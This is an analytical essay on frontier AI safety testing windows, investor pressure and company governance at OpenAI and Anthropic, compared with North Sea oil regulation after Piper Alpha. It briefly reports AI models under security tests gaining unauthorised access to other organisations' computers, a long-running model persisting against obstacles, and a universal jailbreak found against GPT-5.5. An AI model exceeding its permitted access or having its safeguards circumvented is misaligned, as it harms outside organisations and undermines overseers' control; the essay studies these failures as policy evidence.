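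In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing more generally. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, but testers had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the approach "reckless" and said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to Windows Central, the Financial Times also reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, by which point a test lasting days would have ended.

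The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, using custom data and fine-tuning, but had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. OpenAI also tested checkpoints instead of the final models, which a former technical employee considered bad practice. The company replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models, that no standard required fine-tuning, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

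The contrast between six months and a few days somewhat overstates the change. METR, the evaluation organisation, spent about three weeks testing o3 and a smaller model, so at least one tester had more than a few days. GPT-4 is also a single case, and its testing period may have been unusually long. The complaints still deserve weight because they come from people who did the testing, and OpenAI did not claim in response that testing periods were as long as before.

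### Testing times since 2024

Some developers state in their system cards, the technical and safety documents that accompany a model, how long outside evaluators had. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these statements and similar ones by the evaluators, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the entries. The table gives a selection:

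| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
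| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These times did not fall steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. But they are short by the standard of the European Union's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. METR came close to that with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release, while the UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6.

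The models on the list may not be typical, since it leaves out every model whose developer gave no dates. The list also covers only outside testers, and a developer's own staff may have started testing much earlier. Still, a developer would have little reason to understate the time it allowed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 provides the best evidence of what a short testing window prevents. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. More staff to run existing tests faster would not have solved this, because the tests Apollo wanted did not exist yet.

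Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks" for testing. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and rerun them. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, so developers can benefit too. But the developer must assign staff to oversee the work, and a long evaluation may interfere with its release schedule. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, might avoid some of this conflict by starting earlier.

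Safety testing has constraints besides time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. The main measurement still depended heavily on how METR processed the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published.

GPT-5.5 shows why the testing window needs to include time to check fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly check that version, so the public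 had to rely on OpenAI's word. Transformer does not attribute the institute's difficulty to a lack of time, and the fix may have worked.

### Safety documents that come after the model

A developer under pressure can also release a model before publishing the safety evidence, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The model's system card describes red-teaming that continued until late June 2024, more than a month after the launch, so OpenAI must have completed the card after people were already using the model.

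OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released Astra. Six days later it revised the section on whether the model behaves as intended, clarifying which tests it had built after training and adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Such corrections are welcome, but the caveat would have been more useful to customers on release day.

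Anthropic has deliberately separated its fullest safety document, the Risk Report, from its launches. It publishes the report every three to six months rather than with each new model, but it must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. When it decides that a model it uses only internally is significantly riskier, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

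Since July 2026, Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff would not have to add recent developments at short notice. As a result, the latest general assessment could be about seven months old just before the next report is due. Where Anthropic uses outside reviewers, it asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so they may finish after the company has acted on it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing these reviews before its board considers the report.

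One argument for this separation is that if a report has to appear on launch day, the launch date limits the time for writing it as well as the time for testing. A report published on a regular schedule avoids that, but is somewhat out of date.

### How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a model does something dangerous at random once in every 1,000 uses. It behaves well in a single trial with probability 0.999, and in *n* independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. Testers therefore have a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of seeing the failure at least once. The table gives the results for this failure and for one that is ten times rarer:

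| Independent trials | Failure once in 1,000 uses | Failure once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Testers who run 500 trials are more likely to miss a failure that occurs once in every 1,000 uses than to find it. If a million people then each use the model once, about 1,000 of them will encounter that failure. Even a model that fails once in every 167 uses has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 500 trials without a failure.

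If each trial takes a tester ten minutes, five testers need about two working days to run 500 trials and two and a half weeks to run 3,000. Cutting the testing period from two and a half weeks to two days therefore reduces the chance of finding the failure from 95% to 39%.

Automated tests largely remove this constraint. A developer with enough computers can run 3,000 trials at once, and 30,000 for ten times the computing cost. On these assumptions, two days of automated testing could be better than two weeks of manual testing, which is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour.

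### What extra trials leave out

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers recognise a failure when it happens. Automation can make each of these assumptions less realistic.

Suppose the failure occurs every time in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others. Testers write 30 situations and run each one 100 times by computer. That gives them 3,000 trials but only 30 different chances to find the problem, so their probability of finding it is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. To reach 95%, they need 3,000 different situations. Expert red-teamers help by thinking up unusual ones.

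A computer also has to mark the answers. If the failure is again random but the automatic marking misses half of its occurrences, 3,000 trials have a 78% chance of detecting it instead of 95%. Running more trials can make up for this if the marking misses failures at random, but not if it always misses a certain kind of failure.

Some failures develop only over long periods, so short tests will miss them however many are run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long stretches. When staff began using it under monitoring, they saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. Older models had tended to stop when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying.

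A trial with human participants is hard to speed up for a different reason. It measures what people can achieve with the model's help, and adding computers does not shorten the time people need to learn a technique or grow a culture in a laboratory.

These slow tests may become harder to fit in as AI speeds up the rest of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If developers finish models sooner but a laboratory trial still takes months, each trial will cover a smaller share of the models they release.

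### The companies' replies

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, and so release them more often. It therefore wants quick, "scalable" evaluations that can keep up, with periodic "deeper dives" to check that the quick tests are still accurate.

The argument for shorter testing has some merit. A developer that released a model every two months and tested each for six months would have three models waiting at any time, and users would have to keep using an older one that might have weaker safeguards. A thorough study of one model can also support conclusions about a similar successor.

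The approach is weakest when a model differs from its predecessors in some new way, because the last deep study may then have tested for the wrong things. OpenAI's long-running model was such a case, and the company treated the first period of use as part of the testing. It limited the model to monitored internal use, paused access when problems appeared, turned the failures into new tests, and restored access after improving the safeguards. This gives a developer information that no testing period before use could provide, but it protects people only if the first users are few and the developer is prepared to stop.

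Anthropic's experience suggests that testing more often can make the tests worse. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months to account for improvements made after a model's initial training. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, because the shorter cycle had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

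The reason is plausible, because a team that spends ten weeks of every thirteen on a compulsory round has only three left for developing better tests, while a team that does the same round twice a year has sixteen weeks of every twenty-six. But the longer interval also lets a model improve for up to six months before anyone reassesses it fully, and it relaxed a deadline that Anthropic had just admitted missing by three days. Whether the public gained depends on what the teams did with the extra time, which Anthropic's log of changes does not record.

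OpenAI wants quick tests because it releases models often, while Anthropic found that frequent testing left too little time for thorough work. Both accept that a developer cannot run every test on every model. Neither argument justifies skipping tests to meet a launch date, which was the complaint about GPT-4o.

### Whether haste caused the testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed speed, saying in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) that the companies "are not taking the time to do things well".

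The companies' own accounts give causes other than release deadlines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites flaws in training, safeguards the company had not extended to all its internal tests, and a slow response to early warnings. OpenAI had not intended to release the model mainly responsible, so that model had no launch deadline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a misconfigured test system and a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

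A month later, Anthropic came closer to Toner's view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributes the incidents to security practices and the models' behaviour, but adds that by the spring the company had been producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, faster than its systems could vet them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It suspects that the flaws it failed to remove may have contributed to the incidents.

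A company facing questions from lawmakers has good reason not to write that it was in a hurry, and engineers investigating a failure naturally look for faults they can fix. Toner, however, was judging from outside. The published accounts offer some support for the idea that the work had moved faster than the checks, but no support for the narrower claim that a shortened evaluation window caused the incidents.

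OpenAI did delay the release of Astra after the incident. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was some weeks late because the company had paused its work and then "took extra time to make sure that what we're launching is safe". OpenAI said that its new security measures had come at "great cost", and experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) put the computing bill for the investigation alone at between $4 million and $15 million. So even a company in close competition can delay a launch for safety. But OpenAI did so after a very public failure, when releasing on time would have been hard to defend, whereas GPT-4o's testers had only their own unease as a reason for delay.

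OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more delays. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks no developer has solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared standards. Pachocki also argues that stronger models may be needed quickly to build defences, which would put pressure on the same schedules.

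### Late releases and shut platforms

Plant managers who want to keep up production can postpone maintenance or rush it. A developer that leaves a slow test until after release is doing something like postponing maintenance, since the model stays in use while a known question remains unanswered. Squeezing a round of tests into a week is more like rushing a repair. The crew does the job, but nobody has time to check it or to tell the next shift what remains to be done, as happened with the missing valve on Piper Alpha.

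A platform's crew has to shut down high-pressure equipment safely and later restart it in the right order, and a restart can cause an accident. Managers who hesitate to shut down may therefore have a safety reason as well as a commercial one. By contrast, a developer that postpones a launch keeps the model on its own computers, where waiting creates no comparable danger, though staff may go on using it internally. The developer usually loses only revenue and some of its lead.

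That loss can last longer than an oil company's loss from a delay, since the company can still sell the oil later. But under the British test, the cost of a few extra days of testing would seldom be grossly disproportionate to the risk of a disaster on the scale that safety policies describe.

Unlike a platform manager, a developer also has options between launching and stopping. It can release an older version, as OpenAI planned to do if GPT-4o failed its tests. It can also hold back some features, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's multimedia functions, or start with a small group of users, as it did with Astra. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model when a late test turns out badly. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it has the most to lose from a test that finishes after the launch.

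## Investor pressure and company structure

The executives who set launch dates answer to directors, who answer to the people who elect them or fund the company. Investors can therefore affect safety without asking anyone to skip a test. It may be enough that executives expect a delay to reduce the company's funding or the value of its staff's shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures to resist this pressure. These structures mostly control who votes, but money can also influence a company without votes.

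### Channels of pressure

| Channel | How it could weaken safety | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|
| Raising more money | Investors want a new model or higher revenue before they pay | A financing term tied to a release, or a delay cancelled after an investor threatened to withdraw |
| Computing contracts | Bills arrive whether or not the next model is on sale | Internal papers in which managers refuse extra testing because of a coming payment |
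| Staff shareholdings | Employees who might object would lose money if the company slowed down | Staff with large unsold holdings opposing delays that similar colleagues without them support |
| Share price | Executives fear a fall after missing a forecast | Launches bunched before quarterly results, with less testing than at other times |

Evidence that an incentive changed a decision must include some reason to think the developer would have decided differently without it. For Anthropic, there is no public evidence of that kind on any of the four channels, though there is a good deal of information about how large the incentives are.

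Anthropic's need to raise money has eased for now. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sale. It can still draw up to $10 billion more from Google, subject to conditions, and up to $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD as AMD's chips reach delivery and deployment milestones. These terms reward expanding on schedule, but Zinner notes that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

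The computing contracts are a heavier burden. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so these commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue. Anthropic can cover that year from its cash, but it would struggle to survive a long period of flat sales.

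Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them with about $4 billion apiece. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive, but they may still want a high share price because it would increase the value of their donations.

Pressure from the share price is new to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) imagines a launch after the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved computers. The sales staff want to release, the finance chief sees that a delay would reduce the quarter's revenue, and the safety team wants more testing. Sharma asks who can insist on the delay if the chief executive objects.

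### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is the company through which OpenAI has operated since October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

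This legally protects directors who lose money for the sake of safety, but it does not require them to do so. The law does not specify how much weight each of the three interests should get, so a board that released a model early could argue that it had balanced them and found the benefits greater. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing duty. A member of the public harmed by a model could not sue under it, whereas section 3 of the 1974 Act gives British employers a duty towards outsiders that inspectors can enforce.

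The corporation must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

### OpenAI before and after 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, so investors had no vote on who ran the company.

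On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The crisis also put at risk a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, from which many of these employees stood to gain.

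These events show that staff and investors together can defeat a board that has full legal authority. They are weaker evidence that money can overturn a safety decision, because people dispute whether the dismissal was a safety decision. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The employees' financial motives also cannot be separated from their loyalty to Altman or their alarm at how abruptly the board had acted.

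In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive.

OpenAI also committed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and stop a release. On paper, these terms are stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests. But the Foundation and OpenAI Group had almost the same directors at the restructuring, so if the Foundation's directors intervened, they would largely be overruling themselves.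 Most of the Foundation's wealth is also in OpenAI shares, which gives it a financial interest in the company's growth.

### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in it, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust at first chose one of five directors and would gain a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now elects four of seven directors.

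The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees may be independent enough to resist investors but still hesitate to contradict Anthropic's researchers on a technical question.

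The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found in October that the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board was split evenly between its three appointees and the three other directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

For the share sale, Anthropic added a single founder share, held by a company that the seven founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people saying the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share's votes follow the majority of the founders or, if they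 have no majority, divide the way the public's votes do. It also reports that the share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and the official responsible for the safety policy | Decide whether the risks of a model are acceptable | The board can overrule them, and must approve with the trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' models |
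| Board | Replace the chief executive | The trust elects most of its members |
| Trust | Elect and remove four directors | A board committee can challenge its choice for one seat |
| Founders, voting together | Elect three directors and decide most shareholder votes | They cannot fill the trust's four seats |
| Public shareholders | Cast 49.9% of the general vote | They lose whenever the founders agree |
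| Amazon, Google and other partners | Rely on their contracts | Their shares have no general vote |

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, explains that the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, people with large holdings of Anthropic stock can overrule a body that the company designed to have no financial interest in it.

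Outside shareholders can do little to defend the trust. Sharma notes that they can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but apparently neither stake counts because it carries no votes. By a rough estimate, a group of other investors would need about a billion shares to sue, nearly as many as the 1.127 billion that Anthropic sold to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

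The trust's main power is therefore to replace directors. This is slow and drastic, so it is better suited to changing a company that has repeatedly neglected safety than to stopping a particular launch at short notice. The founder share protects the founders from investors who want more caution as much as from those who want less.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety assessments may lead the company to delay a model's release, restrict access to the model or withhold it from general use. The warning may reduce later pressure from investors, because shareholders who bought after reading it would find it harder to argue that the company had misled them about its willingness to delay.

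The prospectus gives less reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. A month later, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators by itself but thought the rest of the plan needed the whole industry. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal business, the company understated both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

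Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing gives about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It can still be called "understated" because a company writes risk factors to tell investors how they might lose money. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts the losses AI could cause its shareholders but not the harm it could do to everyone else.

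The British critics saw a gap between a firm's losses from an accident and the harm to the injured. The same gap exists at frontier AI companies. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and Anthropic itself warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. An investor who thought only about returns would therefore want the company to take too little care, even over a very long horizon.

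### What a six-week delay might cost

Anthropic has not published the cost of delaying a model by six weeks, but the third-quarter accounts allow a rough estimate. It needs five assumptions:

1. Revenue stays at the third-quarter average of $16,956 million ÷ 13, or about $1,304 million a week.
2. Starting to train six weeks late makes the launch six weeks late, with no catching up.
3. Existing models keep selling in the meantime.
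4. The new model would have raised revenue by a fixed percentage from its first day.
5. No customer leaves for good.

The fourth assumption matters most and has the least evidence behind it:

| Rise in revenue from the new model | Revenue lost in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion |
| 25% | $2.0 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion |

The middle figure is more than three times the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, so investors would notice it, but it is less than 2% of what the share sale raised. The true loss could be larger, since revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. Two more quarters at that pace would more than double every figure in the table. If 2% of sales also moved permanently to rivals, the company would lose another $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

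It is easy to count computing bills twice when estimating the cost of a six-week delay. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in computing bills due within a year, and six weeks' share of that is about $8.2 billion, but it owes this money whether or not it delays. The delay wastes the money only if the computers sit idle, and Anthropic can use them for other research or to serve customers.

Sharma proposes that boards model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If the launch would raise revenue by 25%, the delay would cost Anthropic about $4.2 billion. Even losing all its revenue for 90 days would cost about $16.8 billion, which its cash could cover. Anthropic therefore cannot easily argue that it has to release a model to pay its bills, though it could argue that a rival would overtake it.

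### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on 18 November, and trading was due to begin the next day. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary.

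Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Eadicicco described a pause in releasing advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a delayed release and, in the next sentence, delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

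In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model" from November to January. This will probably delay the model's release, but Anthropic had not yet begun pretraining it, so the company was not holding back a finished model from customers.

This makes it harder for outsiders to see what Anthropic gave up. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim would be dangerous to fake, because an employee might expose it. Anthropic also reassigned staff, which is more visible than lost time. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was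 moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He suspects his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate does not measure the benefit of better security, one of the company's main reasons for the delay.

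The episode favours Anthropic as evidence about investors. A month after telling them that pacing was a job for the whole industry, Anthropic accepted a delay that no law or rival had forced on it. Amodei called this "very substantial" in so close a race. But Anthropic announced the delay after the shares had been sold. The passage does not date the decision, so it cannot show whether Anthropic would have announced the same delay while still asking investors for money.

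### What the 7% rise can show

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One opening price is not enough to establish that investors were rewarding the company for being careful.

Buyers could have disliked the delay and bought the shares for other reasons. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but an investor who believed them might have bought because the technology seemed so powerful. The essay also called for legislation, which might protect a leading company from new competitors, and described a next model that apparently needed unusual security.

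The size of the rise is a further reason for doubt. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. 7% of that is about $105 billion, more than fifty times the middle estimate of what the delay would cost.

Suppose investors bought only because the delay made a ruinous accident less likely. If the delay removed all risk of ruin, a 7% rise would mean that they had previously put that risk at about 6.5%, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.065) is roughly 1.07. If it removed half the risk, they would have started from about 12%. Six weeks of security work is very unlikely to have reduced the risk that much.

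New shares also move a lot for no clear reason. If Anthropic's daily share price changes were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the shares would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six. The 5% is invented, because less than two weeks of trading is too little to measure the real figure. Better evidence would come from studying many safety delays at several listed developers and comparing each company's shares with the market and with its rivals' shares over several days.

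Even if investors did reward Anthropic's safety decision, that would not show they had changed it, because Anthropic made the decision before the market reacted. A more useful test will come if the shares fall after a delay and executives have to decide whether to extend the delay.

### Oil companies and the British state

The oil companies in the North Sea also had investors to satisfy, but they usually judged a field by its return on capital, so delay cost them money in a different way. If a company that requires a 20% annual return postpones $1 billion of oil income by six weeks, it can still sell the oil. Provided the price holds, the delay costs it about $1 billion × 0.20 × 6/52, or $23 million. Anthropic cannot recover six weeks of sales of a model that will soon be out of date, so its incentive to hurry may be stronger than an oil company's, relative to the income at stake.

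The British state helped protect those returns through a safeguard in the Oil Taxation Act 1975, which limited petroleum revenue tax when a field's annual profits were low compared with the capital invested in it. The government accepted less tax from such fields because it wanted the oil quickly, which aligned its interests with those of the investors.

No oil company had anything close to Anthropic's trust or its founder share. BP, in which the state owned a large stake, probably came closest. From 1914 the government appointed two directors with a veto, which it had promised to use only on matters such as foreign and defence policy. These directors were independent of private investors, but they represented an owner that wanted the oil as much as anyone did. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in output, which is an improvement on the British arrangement.

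The trust could not have solved the whole North Sea problem, however. Companies cut maintenance in 1986 because lower oil prices had reduced their income, and a board without shareholders to please would still have had to pay its bills. A company's structure can make directors willing to accept a loss, but it cannot supply the money or protect against a government that wants the product as quickly as the investors do.

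## Checks from outside management: inspectors, workers and independent evaluators

A trust or a founder share can change who appoints a developer's directors, but the directors still run a business that has to sell its models. The critics of British self-regulation concluded that safety also needs people who can stop the work and are not responsible for output. They meant a regulator with no stake in production, workers organised well enough to refuse a dangerous job, and inspectors the firm could not choose or dismiss.

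After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain gave its offshore industry a new regulator and safety representatives elected by workers. Frontier AI companies are now subject to some legislation, their employees have some protection if they report dangers, and a few outside evaluators work inside the companies.

### A separate regulator for offshore oil

Lord Cullen's inquiry compared inspectors' 1987 and 1988 reports on Piper Alpha with what witnesses said about the platform. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". He also doubted that such inspections could ever show how well an operator managed safety, even with more inspectors and better guidance. An inspector who spends a day looking at equipment may find a corroded pipe but is less likely to notice a flaw in the permit system.

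In 1991 the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. Regulations made in 1992 then required every operator to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe for its purpose. The operator has to explain how it controls risks, trains key staff, manages changes of shift and oversees contractors, and how it would respond to an emergency. The document typically runs to several hundred pages, and the operator updates it every five years. Once a transitional period ended in November 1995, no platform could lawfully operate unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

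Britain responded to its worst offshore disaster with more self-regulation in one respect, since each operator still chose its own precautions. Steinzor describes the system as a mixture of performance standards and voluntary self-regulation. But the operator now had to persuade a regulator before it could produce oil, and the regulator no longer worked for the minister who wanted oil produced.

### The offshore record since Piper Alpha

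British platforms have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the new system is safer than it might seem, because such disasters are rare under any system. If the old system would have produced one every twenty years on average, the chance of none in the next 38 years would still have been about 15%.

The record on ordinary accidents is less favourable. Charles Woolfson, who co-wrote *Paying for the Piper*, argued around the time of the 1997 election that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since the Piper Alpha disaster. He also reported evidence that companies were "massaging" their injury figures. An inspection of the platform's replacement, Piper Bravo, had just found serious maintenance failings. According to some sources, 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly when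 the platform shut down. The inspectors asked the owners for a written reply within 28 days, although some of the faults went back nearly a year.

This resembles the tolerance that Carson described, even though HSE had no duty to promote oil. But the inspectors found and recorded the faults, which their predecessor on Piper Alpha in June 1988 failed to do.

Woolfson's more damaging evidence comes from confidential letters, which showed officials at the Department of Trade and Industry helping the oil operators' association draw up a list of regulations to cut or simplify. According to a note of one meeting, the energy minister, Tim Eggar, urged the industry to leave "no stone unturned" in looking for more. The government had moved the inspectors away from the department that sponsored the industry, but that department could still try to weaken the rules they enforced.

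Whyte interviewed offshore workers, onshore managers and HSE inspectors about the new system. He concluded that it had been unable to protect workers and that HSE had failed to stop it from gradually deteriorating. In 1993, while operators were preparing their first safety cases, the industry began a joint cost-cutting programme called the Cost Reduction Initiative for the New Era. Whyte wrote from the workers' perspective, and his interviews are better evidence of how the system operated day to day than of how many lives it saved.

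Steinzor took up safety cases after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when some experts were urging the United States to adopt them. She cites HSE's own audit of the North Sea, which found serious gaps, including neglect of the equipment that safety depended on. She also asks how BP, with its long experience of the British system, could have failed so badly in the Gulf of Mexico if safety cases really change a company's culture.

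The BP example is weaker evidence than the audit, because the spill happened under American regulation. The United States had 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, or about 64 facilities each. Even Britain's Department of Energy had one field inspector for every 27 installations at the time of Piper Alpha. Still, BP's record suggests that a company may not keep good habits learned under a strict regulator when it operates under a weaker one.

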